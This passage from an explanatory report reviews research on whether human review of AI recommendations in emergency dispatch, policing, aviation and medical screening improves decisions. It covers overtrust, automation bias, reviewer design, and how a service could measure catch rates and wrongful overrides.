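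These participants had little except how the advice sounded to judge it by. One man who failed to control the bleeding said afterwards that the advice had "actually worked". Another, who also failed, said he trusted ChatGPT because it confirmed what he already suspected. Both groups rated their own ability to cope with difficult situations at about 32 out of 40, so failure did not seem to reduce their confidence in themselves either.

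One woman told ChatGPT that the bleeding was not slowing. It told her to keep pressing, assured her that emergency services were on the way and ended the call. Her first aid score was 2 out of 5, and her trust score was 18. She said that ChatGPT "gave good advice", although she would have liked more guidance.

Participants who had longer conversations with ChatGPT tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.52). Longer conversations may have exposed its weaknesses, or people who already doubted it may have needed more persuading. Grace and colleagues tested many such relationships in a group of only 25, so this correlation may also be due to chance.

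A dispatcher reviewing the instructions might have added the missing ones, such as to keep applying pressure, and might also have raised trust. The simulation had no reviewer, so it didn't test either effect. It also used an old model, and a current one would probably give more consistent instructions. But an untrained person would still have no way to judge those instructions, and would have just as much trouble judging whether a reviewer had done her job.

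*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) is often cited as proof that people trust machines too much in emergencies. Paul Robinette and colleagues let people watch a robot do an ordinary task, then let them choose whether to follow it in a mock fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

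The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through. All of them followed it, even when it had performed badly earlier. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the simulated fire, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

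A hidden researcher was steering the robot, but the volunteers did not know that, so human review does not explain their trust, if it was trust.

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, doubt that following the robot showed trust. They argue that following an instruction is evidence of trust only if the person faces a risk and feels free to refuse. Someone in a smoke-filled building they barely know may feel they have no choice. Robinette's team had asked volunteers whether their decision to follow the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have prompted them to say yes. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people to imagine similar situations and explain why they would comply. One answered, "I have no idea where else i would be expected to go".

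This objection seems right, and it also applies to human review. If people in danger follow instructions because they see no alternative, high compliance with reviewed alerts doesn't show that the review made people trust the alerts. Trained responders have more alternatives than a student in a burning building. A paramedic can examine the patient, and a police officer can stop at a distance and look.

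### Naming a person behind the advice

Weerawardhana and colleagues also tested whether people are more willing to obey a robot when they know a human specialist sent it. They described three situations to 50 people online and asked each person whether they would do what the robot said, and whether their answer would change if a fire marshal, security guard or maintenance officer had deployed it.

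| Robot's instruction | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had sent the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow me to the fire assembly point | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over your identity document | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 32% | 44% |

Naming the fire marshal made only one more person out of 50 willing to follow the robot out of the fire, because nearly everyone already was. Naming the specialist persuaded six more people in each of the other two situations, where people had time to refuse. Naming a human may therefore change behaviour least in situations most like an emergency.

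The specialists had only deployed the robot and had not checked its instruction, so the study did not quite test review. The answers were also hypothetical, and participants who heard the same question twice could guess which change the researchers expected. Some participants became more suspicious when the robot named a person, because a robot could be programmed to say anything. A responder might have the same doubt about a screen that displays "human reviewed" with no name or time.

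The wording also takes time to read or hear. In a separate study with 50 people, Weerawardhana and colleagues added several kinds of reassurance to the robot's instruction, including statistics and a colleague's recommendation. For the fire, the version most often rated highest simply repeated the instruction. One participant said statistics did not seem important to someone who needed to get out.

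A mining experiment compared human and AI warnings more directly. In *Effect of System Type and Information on Miners’ Decisions and Trust*, Owusu-Tweneboah, Awuah-Offei and colleagues asked 200 people to imagine working underground as gas levels rose. The researchers told half that the warnings came from a human-based monitoring system, and the other half that they came from an AI. Some participants in each half received more information about the system than others. Everyone read a message about a gas leak below the danger threshold, then a second message that reported a leak above it and told them what to do.

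The researchers averaged 12 questions about safety and trust into a single score. The AI and human versions got nearly identical scores (P = .957). People who knew more about the system gave higher scores (P = .031), but the amount of information accounted for only about 2% of the variation between participants.

The researchers recruited participants online to match American miners in age, education and sex, but despite the title, the participants were not miners, and nobody was in danger. An experiment of this size could also miss a modest difference between the human and AI versions. Neither group read about an AI whose warnings a person had checked, so the result is only indirect evidence about human review. It does count against the idea that responders distrust a warning because a machine produced it. If that idea is wrong, there is less distrust for human review to reduce.

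Information about a system raises trust in it whether or not the system is reliable. An agency could gain a little trust by describing its review process in detail, even if its reviewers caught hardly any errors.

### A human label can hide mistakes

The closest evidence on reviewed versus unreviewed advice comes from a study of online comments. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments on news stories and asked how logical the comments were. Each person read 32 comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from one or two cases. Everyone read the same comments, but different groups were told that they were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. One group saw no label.

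| Label | Logic rating of flawed comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Participants took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas refined by a person. The second label is closer to reviewed AI advice, but participants trusted it only 0.13 points more than AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

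People rated the sound comments at around 3.8 under every label. When they thought a human was the main author, they rated the flawed comments nearly a point higher and spent about three minutes less on the whole set, or six seconds less per comment. Nahar and colleagues think that participants used the label as a shortcut and examined the reasoning less. The extra trust was undeserved because the label was unrelated to the quality of the comment.

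The label that best fits an emergency depends on where the reviewer sits between the software and the responders. In the kitchen call, the paramedics hear from a dispatcher and may not know that software influenced her, so they would probably treat her instructions as a person's. Police who receive a ShotSpotter alert know that microphones and software detected the sound, so the alert is more like an AI's work with human assistance. If the results carried over, responders would be more likely to become less cautious when software prompts a dispatcher than when a reviewer filters its alerts, though the dispatcher also has more information for catching the software's mistakes.

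This may well not hold for emergency responders. Reading comments at home is very different from driving to a shooting, and responders know things about the people who advise them that a label does not convey. The word "assistance" also does not mean that somebody checked the AI's output. A label such as "a trained analyst confirmed this" might raise trust more, but it might also make people check less.

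### Who gets the credit for a correction

An experiment by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, gives some reason to doubt that responders would learn to value reviewers by watching them catch mistakes. In the experiment, an AI corrected a human adviser, whereas in most emergency arrangements a person corrects the AI.

The 157 participants played students who were planning their courses with a university adviser. They had no way to check the schedule themselves. In half the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. The adviser then found the mistake either by consulting a rule book, by asking an AI to check the schedule, or through an automatic warning from an AI that was monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

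Participants then rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Arrangement | No mistake | Mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Participants trusted the adviser less when the adviser made a mistake, even though it did no harm. When no AI was involved, general trust in the adviser fell from about 85 out of 100 to 64. Participants trusted the AI about equally whether or not it had corrected a mistake. Their trust in the adviser and AI as a team fell slightly on two of three questions.

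The loss looks smaller when an AI caught the mistake, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant, with 22 to 29 people in each. The AI was also never wrong, and participants did not see how it reached its answer, so they had little basis for changing their opinion of it. Kim and colleagues caution against assuming that the effects would be equally strong where safety is at stake.

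This result could apply in two ways to a dispatcher who corrects an AI. If people lose trust in whoever makes a mistake but gain none in whoever catches it, responders who saw the correction would think less of the software and no better of the dispatcher. If people instead hold the human in front of them responsible for everything, as Kim and colleagues suspect, the dispatcher might lose trust even though she caught the software's mistake. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the adviser both made the mistake and dealt with the student. In emergency work, different parties usually have those roles.

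If the second explanation is right, the dispatcher would be in Elish's moral crumple zone, and the dispatch centre would have a reason to hide corrections from responders. But responders who never see a correction cannot learn how often the software is wrong, and they may be unprepared when the reviewer misses a mistake.

### Ambulance crews already check what people tell them

A reviewed recommendation usually reaches an ambulance crew as part of a message from dispatch, and crews do not accept those messages without question. *From 911 to Hospital* reports interviews with 25 American emergency medical technicians and paramedics in June and July 2025. Nineteen described information degrading on its way from the caller to the ambulance, and several compared it to the game of telephone. One had responded to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest. Another said the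 errors usually come from what callers tell dispatch, not from the dispatchers.

Crews already distrust messages that pass through several people, so they have learned to assess every patient themselves, much as dispatchers in Copenhagen kept questioning callers after an alert. A reviewer might make the message more accurate, but she would also be one more person handling it. The crews' own checks are a safeguard against errors. If crews checked less because a centre advertised its review process, they could miss more errors than the reviewer corrected.

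Responders seem to give most weight to whoever has seen the patient. One participant treating a critical patient in a remote area wanted to call a helicopter. A paramedic who had not yet arrived and was hearing the findings through a third person said no. The participant blamed poor communication and a lack of trust. Like that paramedic, a reviewer in a distant office would not have seen the patient, and crews might trust her judgement of a recording or a heart tracing more readily than her view of a patient in front of them.

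When discussing AI, 19 of the 25 worried that it would be inaccurate or invent things. Fifteen feared that it would add to their mental load or distract them, 13 that it would lack human judgement and a sense of the scene, and 11 that it would reduce their autonomy. Nine raised bias, nine raised legal liability, and nine said that staff, especially inexperienced ones, might rely on it too much and lose their skills.

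Human review would address some of these worries better than others. A competent reviewer could remove inaccurate advice before it reached the ambulance and spare the crew from consulting another screen. But review would not protect the crew's autonomy if the advice arrived as an order. It might also make liability even more confusing. One paramedic objected that he would be held liable if he followed a protocol an AI had suggested and it was wrong. If a dispatcher had approved the protocol, the dispatcher could be blamed too, and it would still be unclear whether the paramedic was protected.

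Other participants described a different reason for trusting AI. One paramedic liked an AI tool for medical questions because its answers linked to journal articles he could read himself. That trust depends on being able to check the answer, but few people can read a journal article while treating a patient. Some interviewees also suggested an AI that would check their work, the arrangement Kim and colleagues tested.

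British professionals had similar reservations about machines that instruct the public. *Taking a leap of faith* (Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 26 people, 17 of them from fire and rescue services. Respondents thought such systems could help rescue operations but saw accountability and reliability as continuing obstacles.

Both studies recorded opinions, not how people behaved when given reviewed advice. The American interviews were mainly about AI tools that crews would use themselves. Almost half of the participants were basic-level technicians, with an average of about two and a half years' experience, so they may have had less reason than veteran paramedics to trust their own judgement over a machine's.

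### How much trust a check deserves

Responders should trust a reviewed alert more only to the extent that review makes it more likely to be true. At the hypothetical centre with 10,000 calls, review raised the share of true alerts from 15% to 45%, so crews would be right to trust a reviewed alert more. If the reviewer instead caught 30% of the false alerts and rejected 5% of the true ones, the share would rise only to 20%, though the reviewer could still honestly describe the alerts as human-checked.

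The same review should make crews slightly less trusting when no alert arrives. Before review, about one in 940 calls without an alert was a cardiac arrest. After review by the first reviewer, who rejected nine true alerts, it was about one in 520. The risk is still small, but a crew that assumed no alert meant someone had ruled out cardiac arrest would be wrong more often than before review.

Responders' own checks matter too. Let *c* be the share of false alerts that the reviewer catches. Let *r* be the share that responders would catch by themselves if nobody had reviewed the alerts, and *s* the share they catch when they believe that somebody has. Review reduces the number of false alerts that responders act on only if

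(1 − c)(1 − s) < 1 − r

Suppose officers would normally recognise half of all false alerts on arrival, before drawing their weapons or stopping anyone. If trust in the reviewer cut that to 20%, she would have to catch more than 37.5% of false alerts to reduce the number that officers act on. If they stopped checking altogether, she would have to catch more than half. If their checking did not change, any catch rate above zero would help.

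This assumes that the false alerts she misses are no harder for officers to recognise than the rest. They may well be harder, in which case she would have to catch more. But officers at the scene can see things that an analyst listening to a recording cannot, so their check is especially valuable and it would be a mistake to lose it in exchange for hers.

Researchers could measure how much less carefully responders check advice they believe a person has reviewed by varying the review and the claim of review independently. In a simulation, half of the crews would receive advice that a person had reviewed, and half would receive the software's raw output. Within each half, the researchers would tell some crews that a reviewer had approved the advice and tell the others nothing. They would plant the same errors in the software's output for every crew, then record which crews examined the patient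 before acting, which followed the errors, and how much they said they trusted the advice.

If half of the responders normally checked the patient first, the experiment would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. It would also have to use simulated patients, because no service could falsely tell a crew on a live call that a person had reviewed the advice.

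## Can better design make review work?

Some designs help reviewers catch more wrong advice. But most of the evidence comes from online volunteers and hospital doctors, and one promising effect was smaller when researchers repeated the experiment. Many of the designs also take time. Those best suited to a dispatch centre either rarely interrupt the reviewer or are applied before the emergency starts.

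### Answering before the advice appears

If reviewers make mistakes because they start from the software's answer, a centre could hide that answer until they have given their own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

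In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI named the right one 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others made people answer first, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

| | Advice shown at once | Advice held back | No AI |
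|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Holding the advice back more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people caught, but overall accuracy barely changed. People must therefore have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, and because most of the advice was correct, that loss cancelled most of the gain. Even with the advice held back, people did worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three ways of holding the advice back gave similar results, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

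People who answer first may still abandon a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer on the screen. On the questions that the AI got wrong, participants had answered correctly alone 203 times, and they gave up 94 of those answers (46%). The trauma specialists who treated simulated injured children gave up only two of 31, so answering first may protect people mainly when they know the subject.

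A trial with doctors found no clear benefit from having them assess a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a diagnostic assistant based on GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own assessment first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing their own assessment first took physicians an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six who had not followed the instructions.

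In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the assistant, which was supposed to give an independent second opinion but often repeated what they had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had worked from the case alone. A second opinion that copies the first is unlikely to catch its errors. Dispatch software that analyses the whole conversation could have a similar weakness, because the dispatcher's questions reveal what she suspects.

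Acting on cardiac arrest alerts at once could have saved 20 seconds in Copenhagen. Hiding an alert until the dispatcher had classified the call would also lose some of that saving.

### Warning reviewers about mistakes

Reviewers can read a warning in almost no time before they start work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with the tissue samples from their earlier research. The simulated AI mislabelled every sample with one particular mix of dark and light cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those samples while the AI was on.

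| | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% | – |
| Experiment 2 (198 people online) | 30% | 17% | – |
| Experiment 3 (243 people online) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The warning in the first experiment said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group, which read that 80% were correct, misclassified 20% of the critical samples. In the other two experiments, the warning said more generally that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

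The same general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but had no clear effect in the third. It may have helped more after the researchers switched the AI off. In the third experiment, people who had read the warning then misclassified 15% of the critical samples, compared with 24% for those who had not read it and 6% for those who had never used the AI.

Warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups made similarly few errors on samples the AI labelled correctly. But participants could check those labels by looking at the colours, while a dispatcher can't see the patient.

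Knowing how often an AI fails is not enough to stop people from following its mistakes either. In the first experiment, people who had read no warning estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the warned group's estimate of 27%. They still followed more of its mistakes. The EU's AI Act calls for reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but these results suggest that awareness alone does not reliably protect against it.

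### Questioning the reviewer

Software can also show the reviewer questions about the evidence, or challenges to a decision she has just made. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested questions about the evidence in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Online volunteers decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Everyone saw charts of the proposed landing. Some also saw the satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry, and some of this second group had to answer a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone recorded a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

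The experiment had two phases with 90 people each. The AI was always right in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second. In the second phase, agreement with wrong verdicts fell towards 40% among people with more information about the conditions, so they caught about 60% of the errors. Their agreement with correct verdicts rose towards 100%. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the published version, adds that participants could tell in which situations the AI was unreliable.

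Few remedies improve both rates at once, but this one had an unusual advantage because the AI failed only in certain weather, which participants without the extra screens never saw. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving reviewers the right information than for quizzing them about it. The extra information made the task more demanding, and participants had no time limit. In a follow-up, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), people who saw such information relied less on wrong advice than people who saw explanations of the algorithm, with the same increase in mental demand.

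Questions that an AI generates about its own suggestions have a weaker record. The 18 people who received them in Chen and colleagues' experiment did not become significantly more accurate, though a real improvement could easily go undetected in such a small group.

A much larger study of software that challenges a decision comes from German breast screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read scans with AI software. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

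Radiologists saw 2,233 of these challenges and accepted 1,077, in a group of 260,739 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using the software. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of the accepted cases, although the second radiologist who reads every scan might have found some of those cancers anyway. The median reading time was 99 seconds for challenged scans and 30 seconds for scans the software left unclassified. If each challenge added the 69-second difference, the total would be only about 0.6 seconds per woman screened.

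Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and radiologists did not call back more women for tests. The figures are adjusted for differences between the groups, but this was not a randomised trial.

A dispatch centre could similarly show a cardiac arrest alert only when the dispatcher was about to send a lesser response. In the Copenhagen trial, this would have cut alerts from about 4,900 to 1,600, because dispatchers had already sent the full response in most of the flagged calls. But only about one in 29 of the remaining alerts would have been right, whereas one in 11 challenges to radiologists led to a cancer diagnosis. Dispatchers might soon learn to dismiss the alerts. A stricter threshold would make each alert more credible but would miss some arrests.

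### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Selective review lets the software decide the cases it is confident about. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a version in which the software clears scans it confidently classifies as normal. A radiologist reads the rest without seeing the software's classifications, and the software warns her if she clears a scan it confidently classified as suspicious.

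For dispatch, suppose 100 of the hypothetical centre's 585 alerts are high-confidence and 60 of those are true. The centre sends an ambulance at once for each of the 100, and the reviewer checks the other 485 as accurately as before. Responders then receive 87 true alerts and 131 false ones, compared with 81 and 99 when she checks everything. The centre reaches six more cardiac arrests but makes 32 more wasted trips, and none of the 100 callers waits for the check.

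The Swedish ambulance trial gives some support for this, since staff would probably have made better choices if they had been able to overrule only the less confident suggestions. But more than a fifth of the confident suggestions were wrong.

A system can be confident and wrong because it bases its confidence on patterns in earlier cases. If callers describe a rare emergency in words that usually mean something harmless, the system may confidently clear every one of those calls, and no reviewer will see them.

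Eisemann and colleagues could count some errors of this kind because radiologists still read the scans the software tagged as normal. These radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or about one in 7,700. Radiologists who read scans without the software found 25 among 107,164 that it would have tagged, nearly twice the rate. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, or the difference may come from which scans they chose to read with the software. Neither figure includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

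The right confidence threshold can also change after installation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of a Google system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. The new scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed adjusting. A dispatch centre might have the same problem after changing its phone system or the questions its staff ask.

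A centre could send a random sample of confidently cleared calls to a reviewer as a precaution, but finding missed cases this way would be slow. If one in 940 cleared calls concerned a cardiac arrest, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one such call.

At least one disaster-warning system already uses selective review. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes software that recommends protective action to residents and emergency staff. A city official must review a recommendation when the software's confidence is too low or its advice conflicts with policy. Lim tested the system in a municipal pilot and reported better response times, but that result does not measure how many errors the officials caught.

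### Practice, workload and feedback

Training with planted errors lets reviewers practice catching wrong advice, which they may seldom see on the job. A trainer includes wrong advice in an exercise, then tells reviewers whether they caught it. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The exercise should also include plenty of correct advice. Otherwise reviewers can score well by rejecting everything, and they may carry that habit into real calls.

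The evidence for having dispatchers practise on planted errors is indirect, because none of it measures whether they then catch more real ones. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people relied less on an AI after seeing it fail early, and note that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. General training may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

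Planted errors don't delay callers if they are used only in training sessions. On a live shift, they would take up reviewers' time, and the centre would have to ensure that a fake alert could never reach the police. At Kenwood High School, an alert led officers to students even though it had been cancelled.

Limiting how much advice people have to review could reduce wrongful overrides. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions. One group got an AI's advice on every decision, and another got none on some randomly chosen decisions. Among participants who considered themselves experts, those who always got advice accepted less of it as the session went on, even though all of it was sound. Withholding advice on some decisions prevented much of that decline, but it tended to reduce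 acceptance among the other participants.

Experienced dispatchers might therefore take alerts more seriously if they saw fewer, but new staff might not. The experiment contained no bad advice, so it could not measure how often dispatchers catch it. If the centre capped alerts, it would also have to decide whether to hire another reviewer for the rest, make callers wait or send those alerts through unchecked.

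Recording overrides lets a centre learn from its own calls. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both harmful and helpful changes. It describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's advice and 69.2% afterwards. These averages could mean that the advice changed almost no recommendations, or that it caused about as many mistakes as it corrected.

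Recording each recommendation adds almost no delay if the software does it automatically, but following up what happened to patients takes staff time. Lim's system logs the time, model version and data behind each recommendation, and municipal staff rated their trust in the system at 4.4 out of 5. That rating doesn't show whether they used the log to improve their decisions. Seattle doesn't track how long patients wait for ambulances that nurses order. Those times would help its dispatchers learn which prompts to reject.

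Dispatchers should get feedback on the alerts they dismiss as well as the ones they accept. Otherwise they can learn that they accept too many alerts, but not that they reject too many.

### Is there time for any of this?

Critics can object that slowing people down is a poor fit for emergencies. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is longer than Copenhagen dispatchers took, on average, to recognise a cardiac arrest after an alert. Requiring this wait for every alert would delay help for the patients who need it most, and hurried dispatchers would probably look for a way around it.

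This is a good argument against slowing every decision, but a centre can reserve the slower check for decisions where an error would do more harm than the delay. Suppose software suggests sending 1,000 callers to a nurse line, and 30 of them are seriously ill. A 20-second check on each call that catches 60% of those errors would keep 18 patients out of the wrong queue. For each of those patients, it would add about 18 minutes of waiting in total, spread over about 56 callers. Some of the 18 might otherwise have waited for hours, so the check is probably worthwhile even if it also leads to some unnecessary ambulance trips.

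Sending armed police is another candidate for a slower check, because a wrong decision can injure someone before anyone corrects it. The centre should choose these categories in advance, based on how much harm an error could do. If it chose cases by the software's confidence instead, it would miss the mistakes the software was confident about.

Reviewers can also do some of the thinking before the emergency. In *Beyond Recommendations*, one version of the pilots' software highlighted problems at nearby airports during normal flight, then recommended an airport once something went wrong. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with this version chose an airport 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots who got only the recommendation, though the difference could be due to chance. When their destination closed, three of eight pilots with this version chose the flawed recommendation without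 considering traffic, compared with six of eight who got only the recommendation.

With eight pilots in each group, these results are only suggestive. The hints also put some pilots off airports they considered perfectly safe, by highlighting slightly wet runways in red. Still, a dispatch centre could try the same approach by showing staff which roads are closed and which ambulances are free before a call comes in, when checking that information doesn't delay anyone.

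### What a service would have to measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a demanding definition of appropriate reliance, under which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To test this, Mishra and colleagues sort decisions into four groups by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. A dispatch centre needs the number of decisions in all four groups to calculate its catch rate and wrongful override rate.

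The centre would also need to record how long each check took and, for at least a sample of calls, what the reviewer thought before she saw the advice. To count missed emergencies, it would have to follow up dismissed alerts and a sample of calls with no alert. It should break the results down by caller group and by how busy the shift was.

Even a complete record may leave a lot of uncertainty. The hypothetical reviewer rejected nine of 90 true alerts in 10,000 calls, so her underlying wrongful override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. She might be removing 80 false alerts for each true one she loses, or only 25. A centre could reasonably keep her in the first case but not the second, and it would need several times as many calls to tell which figure is closer.

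The log also can't show what responders would have done without the reviewer. To find out, a centre that filters its alerts could send a random tenth straight to ambulance crews, then compare these with the filtered alerts on how soon help reached patients and how many trips were unnecessary. It should start with alerts where a wrong response is easy to reverse.
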